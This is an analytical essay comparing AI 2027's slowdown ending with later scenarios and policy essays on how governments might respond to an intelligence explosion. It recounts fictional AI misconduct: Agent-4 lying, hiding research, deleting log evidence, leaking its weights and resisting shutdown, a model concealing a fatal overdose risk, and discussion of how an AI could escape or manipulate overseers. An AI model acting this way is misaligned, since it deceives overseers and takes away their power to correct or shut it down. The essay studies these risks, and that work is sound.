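By December, senior officials and the most powerful members of Congress consult Agent-5 for hours a day. The team calls this probably the last month when humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The AI systems in Washington and Beijing then use the arms race to gain control of weapons and factories, arrange a sham peace between the two countries, and kill almost everyone in 2030. For about two months after the October vote, officials could still have reversed it, and the treaty offer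 was their best opportunity to do so.

### After the vote to slow down

At the start of the slowdown, the committee has OpenBrain lock the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, but doesn't immediately shut Agent-4 down, because the members who favour speed are still strong. The copies must now send each other messages in English, and weaker AI systems can read them all. Copies that lied in the past have to invent new lies to support the old ones. The alignment team collects the lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

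OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. They take saved versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain. When the researchers press for details, the copies contradict each other because they can't coordinate their answers.

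The researchers eventually discover that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability, which means understanding how an AI system works inside. Agent-4 was hiding its results so it could use them to make its successor loyal to itself. This evidence is enough for OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down. AI 2027 adds in a side note that most people would have been convinced by far less.

In the October vote, the majority therefore agrees only to restrict Agent-4 while others investigate, and the investigation produces the evidence for the harder decision to shut it down. Officials who find a shutdown too drastic on circumstantial evidence might still accept a restriction. But this step takes time, and it only helps if it makes the AI easier to investigate. Extra training, the option taken in the race branch, makes the AI harder to investigate.

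The researchers replace Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but any serious plotting would show up in its written reasoning. The team is less cautious about how it trains Safer-1. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help, because research now moves too fast for people to keep up unaided and the company thinks it can control Agent-4.

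### What the slowdown costs

A month of research with Agent-4 yields about 70 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, while a month with Safer-1 yields barely 20. OpenBrain also spends October training a model that is less capable than the one it had in September.

| Time | OpenBrain's progress multiplier | OpenBrain's share of world computing power | Position against DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
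| October 2027, with Agent-4 | about 70 | 20% | two months ahead |
| October 2027, with Safer-1 | about 20 | 20% | lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | not given | 50% | level |
| February 2028, with Safer-3 | 200 | 50% | slightly ahead (DeepCent at 150) |

The two countries are level by December, which fits the scenario's other numbers. DeepCent's multiplier was 10 in August and OpenBrain's had reached 10 in June, so DeepCent seems to follow OpenBrain's path two months later. If OpenBrain made no progress from the start of October, DeepCent would catch up at the start of December. American hackers slow DeepCent by about a quarter. If they did so throughout, it would catch up after about two and two-thirds months, in the second half of December. DeepCent would take longer if its multiplier stayed at 10, but in the scenario its AI keeps improving.

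In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has 10 percent, so its lead over DeepCent grows from twofold to fivefold. Other American owners hold another 20 percent, but it is scattered, hard to secure or needed for other uses.

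The extra computing power can't immediately make up for the loss of Agent-4. Even if research speed rose in full proportion, two and a half times 20 is only 50, well short of 70. The benefit comes later, as Safer-1's successors improve, and even then it is modest. In February, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has 150, so OpenBrain gains 50 months' worth of ordinary progress on DeepCent each month. DeepCent could cover that in about ten days, so five times the computing power adds roughly ten days a month to the lead.

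This part of the story depends heavily on the rival chief executives cooperating. They accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. If they fought in court, OpenBrain would be level with DeepCent by December, with only twice DeepCent's computing power. A government planning for such a decision would do better to arrange the merger first, because it could then sustain a longer slowdown.

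After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and all of them must approve changes to the rules that the AI follows. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. To protect themselves from each other, the members agree that each of them can read everyone's conversations with the AI. The slowdown began as a response to misalignment, but it has put about ten to twenty people in control of the most powerful technology in the country.

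### No treaty in December, and the return to racing

In December, China again wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. It fears that America's advantage in computing power will soon be impossible to overcome. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator, and engineers on both sides have been developing ways to check compliance. But the governments do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that these methods would detect cheating.

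The treaty therefore fails in both branches, with America three months ahead in one and the countries level in the other. This suggests that the team doesn't expect parity alone to produce a deal. But the comparison is imperfect, because Washington has just acquired five times as much computing power as DeepCent and has good reason to expect to pull ahead.

By February, OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The President asks it for advice, and it gives him three options. America can hold its AI back and let China overtake it, race hard until it can defeat China, or accept a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. After consulting the committee, the President decides to race. He thinks that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. The objection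 about how great powers behave applies even more strongly here, because in this branch a trustworthy adviser has just told the President that a deal is possible.

The slowdown has lasted about four months. Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours as using up the lead on safety research, then racing as before but with trustworthy AI. When OpenBrain builds a superintelligence in April 2028, some of its alignment researchers beg for more time and don't get it, because DeepCent is too close behind.

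In this ending, the AI systems finally negotiate a treaty in July. China's AI is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government, and the American AI reports the whole bargain to the White House. In 2030, a coup planned by the AI systems removes the Chinese Communist Party from power, confirming Beijing's fears about losing the race. People survive and most become very comfortable, but a small group of Americans controls the AI.

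Harms doubts that even this much coordination would hold. He expects if either country stopped and went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, he thinks people who opposed the pause would take the models abroad and start again there. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

### What the team thinks of its two endings

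The AI 2027 team says in an appendix that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they don't endorse many of the later choices in either branch.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the slowdown ending shows humanity "getting quite lucky", that it is not a safe or responsible plan, and that things could go terribly wrong at every point along it. He also said that a significant group of people at AI companies are aiming for something like it. They want to win the race so that they can use their lead to work on safety when the work becomes dangerous. This may leave them little time, because in the scenario a two-month lead allows only about two months of safety work.

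Kokotajlo would rather see domestic regulation and international deals. In Axios' *First look* (2026), his co-author Thomas Larsen describes a plan to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The committee in AI 2027 asks how long America can risk slowing down alone and never considers anything on that scale.

### Would Agent-4 accept a shutdown?

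Harms thinks Agent-4 would see the vote coming, because it would have read AI 2027 and would know that an oversight committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape from its datacentres as a precaution and to set up contingencies that trigger if OpenBrain turns it off. If a scandal led to a shutdown, he expects it to campaign for recognition as a person, and he thinks countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would happily host it.

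AI 2027 argues that escape would be a bad gamble for Agent-4. Someone would eventually notice, and an AI that stays put and seems trustworthy will get to design its successor. The team admits in a footnote that this could be wrong. Agent-4 might find it hard to make a successor loyal to itself. Getting caught might do it little harm if the company was in too much of a hurry to fix the problem properly. Copies outside the datacentre could also act faster, without waiting for human approval.

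The answer is convincing for early September, when OpenBrain is giving Agent-4 more and more responsibility, but much less so after the leak. Waiting then makes sense only if Agent-4 expects to win the vote, and the vote is close. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it may well notice people preparing to lock its memory. AI 2027 estimates in another footnote that Agent-4 could probably find weaknesses in the servers it runs on and take control of some of them.

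One AI 2027 author has replied to readers who raised this objection that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but not good enough at company politics to get the outcome it wants. The committee might also decide in private and lock the memory before Agent-4 could react. The author conceded that Agent-4 had some plausible alternatives to open escape, such as planting a hidden way back into the network or letting a competitor steal its weights. Players in the team's exercises had not tried these, perhaps only because they hadn't thought of them.

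The author concedes more in the other reply, saying that if Agent-4 could manipulate the committee, the result would be the race ending. With a 6–4 split, it would need to win over only two members, perhaps by leaking something embarrassing about them or by giving better advice to those who want to continue. The objection therefore makes a slowdown less likely than the two evenly presented endings suggest, though still possible. It also means that officials should deliberate where the AI can't observe them, which would be difficult in a company that the AI largely runs. In a scenario written later, Agent-4 resists.

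### How much technical luck the slowdown needs

Harms calls the slowdown ending a collection of "wildly optimistic miracles", but praises it as an exercise in hope. One critic in an 80,000 Hours video about the scenario similarly thought it looked like a fantasy that people slow down a little, use AI to solve the alignment problem, and it just works.

Several things have to go right. Agent-4's isolated copies have to contradict each other, and its hidden discoveries have to be simple enough for people to understand. Safer-1 has to reveal its real reasoning when it thinks in English. Then, by January, researchers have to find a training method that gives Safer-2 the right goals, although earlier methods had at best made models appear to have them.

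*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* describes the technical plan and says that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to carry it out alone. In the plan, AI systems write all the code and do most of the thinking, while people read the reports, argue about them and decide what to trust. At a multiplier of 20, three months would produce five years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the schedule is more plausible than it looks.

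But the multiplier measures progress in making AI more capable, which researchers can check by testing whether the new model scores better. They have no equally simple test for whether a model has the right goals, so alignment research might speed up much less. Reading and arguing also happen at human speed. If the alignment work took six months instead of three, DeepCent would be well ahead before Safer-2 was ready, unless the extra computing power made up the difference.

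The outcome still depends on luck after January. People can read Safer-2's reasoning, but Safer-3's is not fully transparent. The researchers let Safer-3 design Safer-4, a superintelligence, because the safety case seems good enough. AI systems have written most of the tests of Safer-4 and the arguments for its safety. The alignment team knows that if it has made a mistake, it won't be able to find out until it is too late.

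## Scenarios written after AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has since published two scenarios that change the assumptions behind the October vote. In one from early 2026, OpenBrain has close American rivals and Agent-4 fights its shutdown. In AI 2040: Plan A, published that July, the US government makes good decisions.

### Three American companies a month apart

Steven Veld wrote the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped him choose the events, which they consider at least plausible. Veld keeps AI 2027's dates so that readers can trace a different outcome to his changes. OpenBrain starts 2027 only a month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. DeepCent is more than six months behind.

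He also makes some smaller changes. Alignment is slightly easier, and the American government responds somewhat more competently. So when officials do better than in AI 2027, part of the improvement is assumed rather than caused by competition.

China steals Agent-2 as before, and the White House again tightens security, this time at all three companies. The companies comply but keep developing AI at full speed, because any company that slowed down alone would lose to the other two. A government order slowing all three at once would remove that risk, but nobody in the scenario suggests one.

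Officials do more after something goes wrong with a product. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can keep its best systems to itself, but the companies in Veld's scenario need customers and investors, so they sell theirs earlier. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. Neuro-2 makes the software faster by removing a safety check that is rarely needed. Four intensive care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph's researchers read the logs and find that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers.

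People are already angry about unemployment, and protests break out in several states. The White House assigns more federal staff to oversee each company. Congress passes a long-debated bill requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for national security testing. The bill also authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. All this happens by June, four months before anyone leaks a memo about Agent-4.

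One reader commented under the scenario that four deaths would be in the news for a single day, and guessed that it would take about ten thousand to move the public this far. Four deaths do seem too few by themselves, but in the story Congress already has a bill to pass and the public already has a grievance, so the deaths only have to be enough to settle an argument that is well under way. The discovery that the model knew the risk also makes the case harder to dismiss as an ordinary software fault.

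### A president with a second opinion

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the President can consult another company's AI, which he couldn't do in AI 2027. He orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment under the supervision of the Department of Energy. In a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise.

The results are still ambiguous. Elara-3 is right that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 is more capable and has already deleted the worst evidence from its logs. It also draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. The government's experts conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. They also conclude that a misaligned model this capable could probably protect its goals from further training, so the developers would have to start again with a new model. This rules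 out the extra safety training that OpenBrain's chief executive offers as a compromise in AI 2027. The President orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4.

By October, domestic competition has given the government more options. Officials have a source of evidence that OpenBrain doesn't control. They also have a strong system to continue with, whereas OpenBrain in AI 2027 has to fall back on the much weaker Safer-1. The decision therefore gives up less capability, and the President makes it based on a probability instead of waiting for proof.

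These advantages exist only if at least one company has built an aligned AI, and Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the project. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the two systems might have vouched for each other. Agent-4 forms this kind of alliance with DeepCent's model in the same story.

Veld also gives little weight to the risk that competition will make companies neglect safety. He points out that OpenBrain already spends only 3 percent of its computing power on alignment in AI 2027, so it has little left to cut. His other two companies spend 7 and 9 percent by the summer. If they had cut that to 3 percent to keep up with OpenBrain, the President might have had three untrustworthy systems to choose from in October.

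### What resistance does to the decision

Agent-4 has prepared for the shutdown. In early October, it used its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and hid the theft. When the President orders the shutdown, he doesn't know that DeepCent has a copy. Agent-4 has passed its research insights to DeepCent's model, and by November China is ahead for the first time. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has also copied itself to computers around the world.

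The shutdown therefore loses America its lead without removing the danger. The President now uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which devotes 20 percent of its total compute to alignment and control. He also sets up an Oversight Committee, but only after the decision about Agent-4, unlike in AI 2027.

On 5 November, Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to several dozen governments. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil, and Agent-4 gains influence over their weapons. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

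This is the second point at which Washington has to choose. America has just regained a narrow lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 persuades them not to by arguing that Agent-4 and its Chinese ally are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as a human government would. The AI systems then negotiate a settlement among themselves, and the White House accepts it. The settlement includes a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of outer space. The President in AI 2027's slowdown ending hears of a similar compromise and races anyway, but Veld's President has already seen an attack, and his adviser argues for the deal rather than just listing it as an option.

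Veld finds it plausible that the treaty would collapse and says he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to model, so the treaty should not be read as a prediction. He tried two other endings first and was surprised to end up so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, which he admits could reflect his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's exercises. He thinks America might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war.

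His treaty is also very expensive. In late October, the government starts spending heavily on ways to verify a pause, but the methods aren't ready for worldwide use in December. The countries therefore have to switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the cables between the remaining chips, so that inspectors can see that nobody is training a model. This throws the economy into disarray. Two months is too short to develop and install better methods, so a government that wants a cheaper pause has to start paying for them before it knows it needs one.

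### A decision made after an election

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled Plan A, puts the decision later and gives the government more time to prepare. Its announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo says in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* that the scenario assumes the government does what the team recommends. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this assumption applies only to America. He says other countries behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have reason to.

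The authors don't expect events to go this way. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, gives their estimate that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo adds that even then, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe.

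The decision belongs to a newly elected president. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, explains that AI dominates the 2028 election because by then its importance is obvious to everyone. The candidates propose bold measures, and in 2029 the winner carries one out. The scenario sketches five:

- Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed with China.
- Plan B is to sabotage China and other rivals to gain time.
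- Plan C is to spend America's lead on safety work, roughly as in AI 2027's slowdown ending.
- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan S is to shut the whole effort down.

Voters have therefore had a whole campaign to hear about the danger, instead of the few weeks between the leak and the vote in AI 2027. This requires AI progress to be slow enough for an election to come before the intelligence explosion. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which leaves the new president about a year to act.

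### What persuades Washington and Beijing

In Alexander's account, the US government changes its mind after several scares like the one Anthropic's Mythos model caused in 2026. Officials conclude that they can't control events while the race continues, but their analysts warn that if America slows down alone, China will carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. Only a slowdown by both countries would address both concerns, so the president proposes that they regulate AI jointly.

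China accepts for some of the same reasons. Its leaders also think that AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and they can't rule out a catastrophe. In addition, they are losing and prefer an enforced tie to defeat. China wants a deal for this reason in AI 2027 too. The difference in Plan A is that America agrees.

In interview extracts published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives the best argument for why the leading power might restrain itself to get an AI agreement. It has done so before to get a nuclear agreement, and he argues that it has more to fear from its own AI than it had from its own nuclear weapons. Those weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, whereas he thinks that under current conditions its AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. Superintelligence would also be extremely useful to a president trying to become a dictator at home,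 while a nuclear arsenal would be of little use.

He expects the agreement to resemble American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War more than a treaty that two governments sign and then carry out separately. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, even while the two countries spied on each other.

### The order of steps and how each side checks the other

In *Executive summary*, the Substack writer hardlyworking1 describes the first steps toward a detailed agreement. Each country declares where its AI computing power is. The whole world then stops all new training runs, though existing models can probably keep serving customers. Training resumes after long negotiations. The pause comes before the agreement so that neither side can use the talks to get ahead.

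The checks start with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. Alexander says that all of these companies and factories are in America, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Inspectors at the factories ensure that new chips go only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in datacentres too large to hide, and sales records help to find the rest. The team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips into licensed datacentres that the other can audit, using monitoring devices that need another one or two years of development. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new datacentre.

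If China owned a tenth of the world's chips and hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its stock, its secret project would have 0.15 percent of the world's AI computing power. Alexander reports that the team thinks such a project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project puts the secret project's chance of victory below 10 percent. A reader objected that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. The objection is fair for a country that is losing the race, although the agreement would also slow China's declared projects.

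From the early 2030s, the two countries raise their shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the top human experts and use vast numbers of these systems for alignment research. If that research doesn't succeed, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the scenario, the research succeeds, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

The companies meanwhile publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about everything except the weights. He hopes this will improve safety research, expose anyone who gives an AI secret loyalties, and let other companies and countries catch up. In AI 2027 and Veld's scenario, the government deals with a crisis by merging companies. Plan A aims for several comparable companies in several countries, because it treats a monopoly on advanced AI as a danger in itself.

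A long slowdown carries a risk that a short one doesn't, because factories keep making chips. If the agreement broke down after some years, the countries would have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power to race with, and the next intelligence explosion would be faster than the one they had avoided. The plan therefore makes the new datacentres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's, or both could build in third countries, with American datacentres in Mongolia, say, and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new computers without attacking its homeland.

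The same fear that the agreement would collapse is why the team doesn't recommend shutting AI development down altogether. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He also expects AI to need less and less hardware, until anyone could hide enough of it to build a dangerous system. He wants the countries to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

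### Testing a policy by writing the story

In a 2025 post, the AI Futures Project described a method it calls scenario scrutiny, which tests a policy by writing a plausible story in which it works. A one-line proposal such as "negotiate a pause with China" leaves out who inspects the datacentres, what happens to hidden chips and what each side does if the other cheats. An author who has to describe events in 2031 must answer these questions, and may find that some step can't be made plausible.

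Plan A gives examples of what this can reveal. Kokotajlo says that slowing down, publishing research and sharing AI widely would together cause a problem by letting computing power accumulate, which is why the plan needs a way to destroy it. The critical essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* credits Plan A with working through the case of a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

But the authors don't apply this test to the American decision. The president chooses Plan A because they want him to, so the story can show what a real president would need to have ready but not whether he would make that choice. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Zvi reports that Thomas Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

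### Objections to Plan A

The bargain itself may be the weakest part. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like the deal because it would get American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better verification doesn't help, because the two sides would disagree about who should be ahead even if neither could cheat.

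Kokotajlo's argument about the danger to the leader is an answer to this only for officials who share his fear. A reader of the project's announcement doubted that many would. The reader wrote that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that Plan A assumes they will have adopted the AI safety community's view of both by 2028.

Kokotajlo has since changed his view of where to start, and told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States can begin without an agreement with China, and the analysts in Plan A's story exaggerate the risk of going first. His reasoning seems plausible while Chinese companies learn mainly from American ones, but less so once China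 has an AI that can do research by itself. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, DeepCent has a stolen one and catches up in about two months. Regulating American companies first therefore works better the earlier it starts.

Other critics ask who would make the many decisions after the first. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal, because the plan explains in detail how governments would see what computers are doing but has no procedure for deciding what those computers may do. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone has to judge whether missing chips are an accounting error or a secret project, and whether an argument that a system is safe is sound. OpenBrain's committee faces the same difficulty with the September memo, as do Veld's officials after a week of tests. Under Plan A, two rival governments would have to resolve such questions together every time they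 raised the limit.

In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers who publish freely may find an algorithm so efficient that it makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, which would make inspecting datacentres useless. The commenter wanted legal limits on sharing such knowledge, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The project replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another commenter said that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret, which would make the agreement less stable. Neither openness nor secrecy solves the problem, so its seriousness depends largely on how likely such a discovery is.

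A reader of the announcement also objected that Plan A leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that nationalisation would be the simplest promise to make when the companies are unpopular and candidates are competing to sound decisive, and that the Defense Production Act already gives a president some of the powers. This is a serious gap because the story depends on an election. The reader's doubt that a deal with China is compatible with private ownership goes too far, since inspectors can count chips whoever owns them. But a president who had taken over the companies would be less willing to let power spread among many of them, as Plan A requires.

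Some critics think Plan A doesn't go far enough. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts it would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He still thinks it is worth attempting, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down. Many other people reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible and thinks the two sides' intuitions about what superintelligence could do are too different to reconcile. Zvi replies that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so. That seems right, because the plan's drawbacks are worth accepting only if the danger is real.

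### What other governments can do

Europe's main role in AI 2027 is to host summits. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* gives Europe a larger role, partly because it doesn't assume that an intelligence explosion will happen. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress levels off, and in whether one organisation dominates advanced AI or many compete. Each scenario splits into two endings.

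A government can face a decision about an intelligence explosion only in the scenarios where AI research speeds itself up. If one organisation dominates, a government with authority over it has only one developer to restrain, while other governments have little influence. If many organisations compete, more governments may have authority over a developer, but each can restrain only some of the developers.

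In The Plateau, a scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, no government has to decide how to respond to an intelligence explosion. Developers run short of data, and AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their work instead of mastering tasks. American investment stalls. Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 the most useful systems are small, cheap and adapted to local languages. A European government that had spent everything on preparing for a superintelligence crisis would have missed the opportunity to build them.

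The Centre recommends resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, public information and institutions, along with strong defences against misuse of openly available models. A country can work on all of these without permission from Washington or Beijing. They would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, but they wouldn't give the country any influence over whether OpenBrain slows down.

Veld's scenario shows an alarming way of getting such influence. Washington competes for other governments only once Agent-4, a misaligned AI, offers itself to them. It sets aside 15 percent of America's AI computing power for countries that let American auditors inspect their large datacentres, and opens its own to inspection in return. Its closest allies, among them Britain, Germany, France and Japan, get limited votes on the Oversight Committee, covering the most important decisions, including any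 that could give America a decisive strategic advantage. In AI 2027, the same allies receive obsolete models.

Under Plan A, most other countries join as observers with little say in decisions. They accept the rules in return for access to AI, a share of the wealth, and datacentres on their territory. Alexander says their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI by itself. That is doubtful for countries in the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours says the agreement would eventually have to include them, and Taiwan makes most of the chips that the inspectors would be counting.

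Countries that host the datacentres would also have bargaining power, but they would be taking a risk, because the plan places datacentres abroad so that a rival can destroy them without starting a world war. Kyle Corbitt, a critic Zvi quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese datacentres placed there because Canada is a soft target for the United States. Zvi thinks the money could persuade them. If it didn't, the two powers would have to rely on kill switches, and each would have to trust that the other's switch still worked.

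## Essays and forecasts of how governments would respond

Plan A gives a new president a year to act and a detailed plan to carry out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an essay written for the research nonprofit Forethought, asks whether a real government would have time to make such a decision well. It says much less about what officials would choose than Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which expects Washington to race, or *Superintelligence Strategy*, which expects fear of sabotage to hold governments back.

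### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine that everything scientists, engineers and political movements did between 1925 and 2025 had happened by 1935. In this compressed history, the first Moon landing comes in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

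If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The trouble is that people would still think, argue and learn at their usual pace, and legislatures and elections would keep to their calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advances at ten times its usual pace, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after twenty years' worth of new technology, and a treaty that takes five years arrives after fifty.

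They think something like this is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers that developers could run grows about 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow at roughly that rate.

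MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or slightly less than double every year. This accounts for discoveries getting harder to make and for researchers who work at the same time duplicating each other's efforts. In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing and AI effort increases only fivefold a year, which still makes it about ten million times larger after ten years.

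More AI thinking alone may not speed up research enough, because drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly even if medicine did not. They also expect researchers with far more thinking available to design much better experiments. To allow for the remaining limits, they raise the required growth in AI effort by another factor of ten. That factor is a guess, but their conservative case leaves a lot of room for it to be wrong. A government would also be in trouble well below the tenfold pace, since at three times the usual speed, a law that takes two years would arrive after six years' worth of progress.

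Their argument also applies without an intelligence explosion like the one in AI 2027. They give roughly even odds that AI improving its own software would lead to accelerating progress, and their conservative case assumes that it doesn't. Even without that acceleration, officials could face a decade of new weapons, surveillance methods and economic upheaval at a pace their institutions can't match.

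### Which preparations can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think problems besides alignment are worth preparing for if they arrive before AI can help with them, or if their solutions are available only for a limited time. Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. They argue that nothing else matters if alignment fails, and that a superintelligent AI can solve the remaining problems if alignment succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as drug discovery, where there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster.

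Someone might seize power before superintelligence arrives, using AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or a company, and the superintelligence that came later would then belong to them. Other preparations take a long time. Terms of office last for years, so the people who will face the decision may already hold their jobs when the explosion starts. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments can change procurement and secrecy rules, but probably not in the middle of a crisis.

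Rivals may also be able to make a deal only before one of them has won, because the winner would have no reason to sign. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will win, both could gain by agreeing that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. AI 2027 fits this argument fairly well, since Washington passes up a treaty once when it is ahead and again when consolidating computing power gives it reason to expect to win.

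The bargain depends on how leaders value power. A sure 20 percent and a one-in-five chance of everything are equal on average, so preferring the sure share only makes sense if each additional bit of power is worth less than the one before. That is probably true of wealth but less clear for security, because a country with 20 percent of the world's power may not keep it if a rival with the other 80 percent changes its mind. The agreement would therefore have to bind the winner. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope that AI will help.

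MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without one, officials may never see a clear moment to react if each advance looks modest. Automating half the work might only double the speed of research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research is already three times as fast by January 2027, so the trigger would probably have been reached at least seven months before the White House recognises what is happening. But somebody would have to measure how much of the work AI has automated, and the company doing the research would have the data. Reaching the trigger would also only start a discussion unless governments had already agreed what to do next, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't propose a particular response.

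### How little this says about racing or pausing

MacAskill and Moorhouse briefly discuss slowing down as one of several ways to give decision-makers more time, and describe three routes to a slowdown. They don't predict whether a government would race or pause.

- The leading country could build a large lead and use it to slow down when progress is fastest. It might keep the lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and benefits with the countries behind it.
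- Governments could adopt rules that make sense on other grounds, such as compulsory safety tests before release. These would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they would favour countries without them.
- Developers could start the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it is spread over a longer period. If they find better algorithms now, fewer will be left to find all at once when AI takes over the research.

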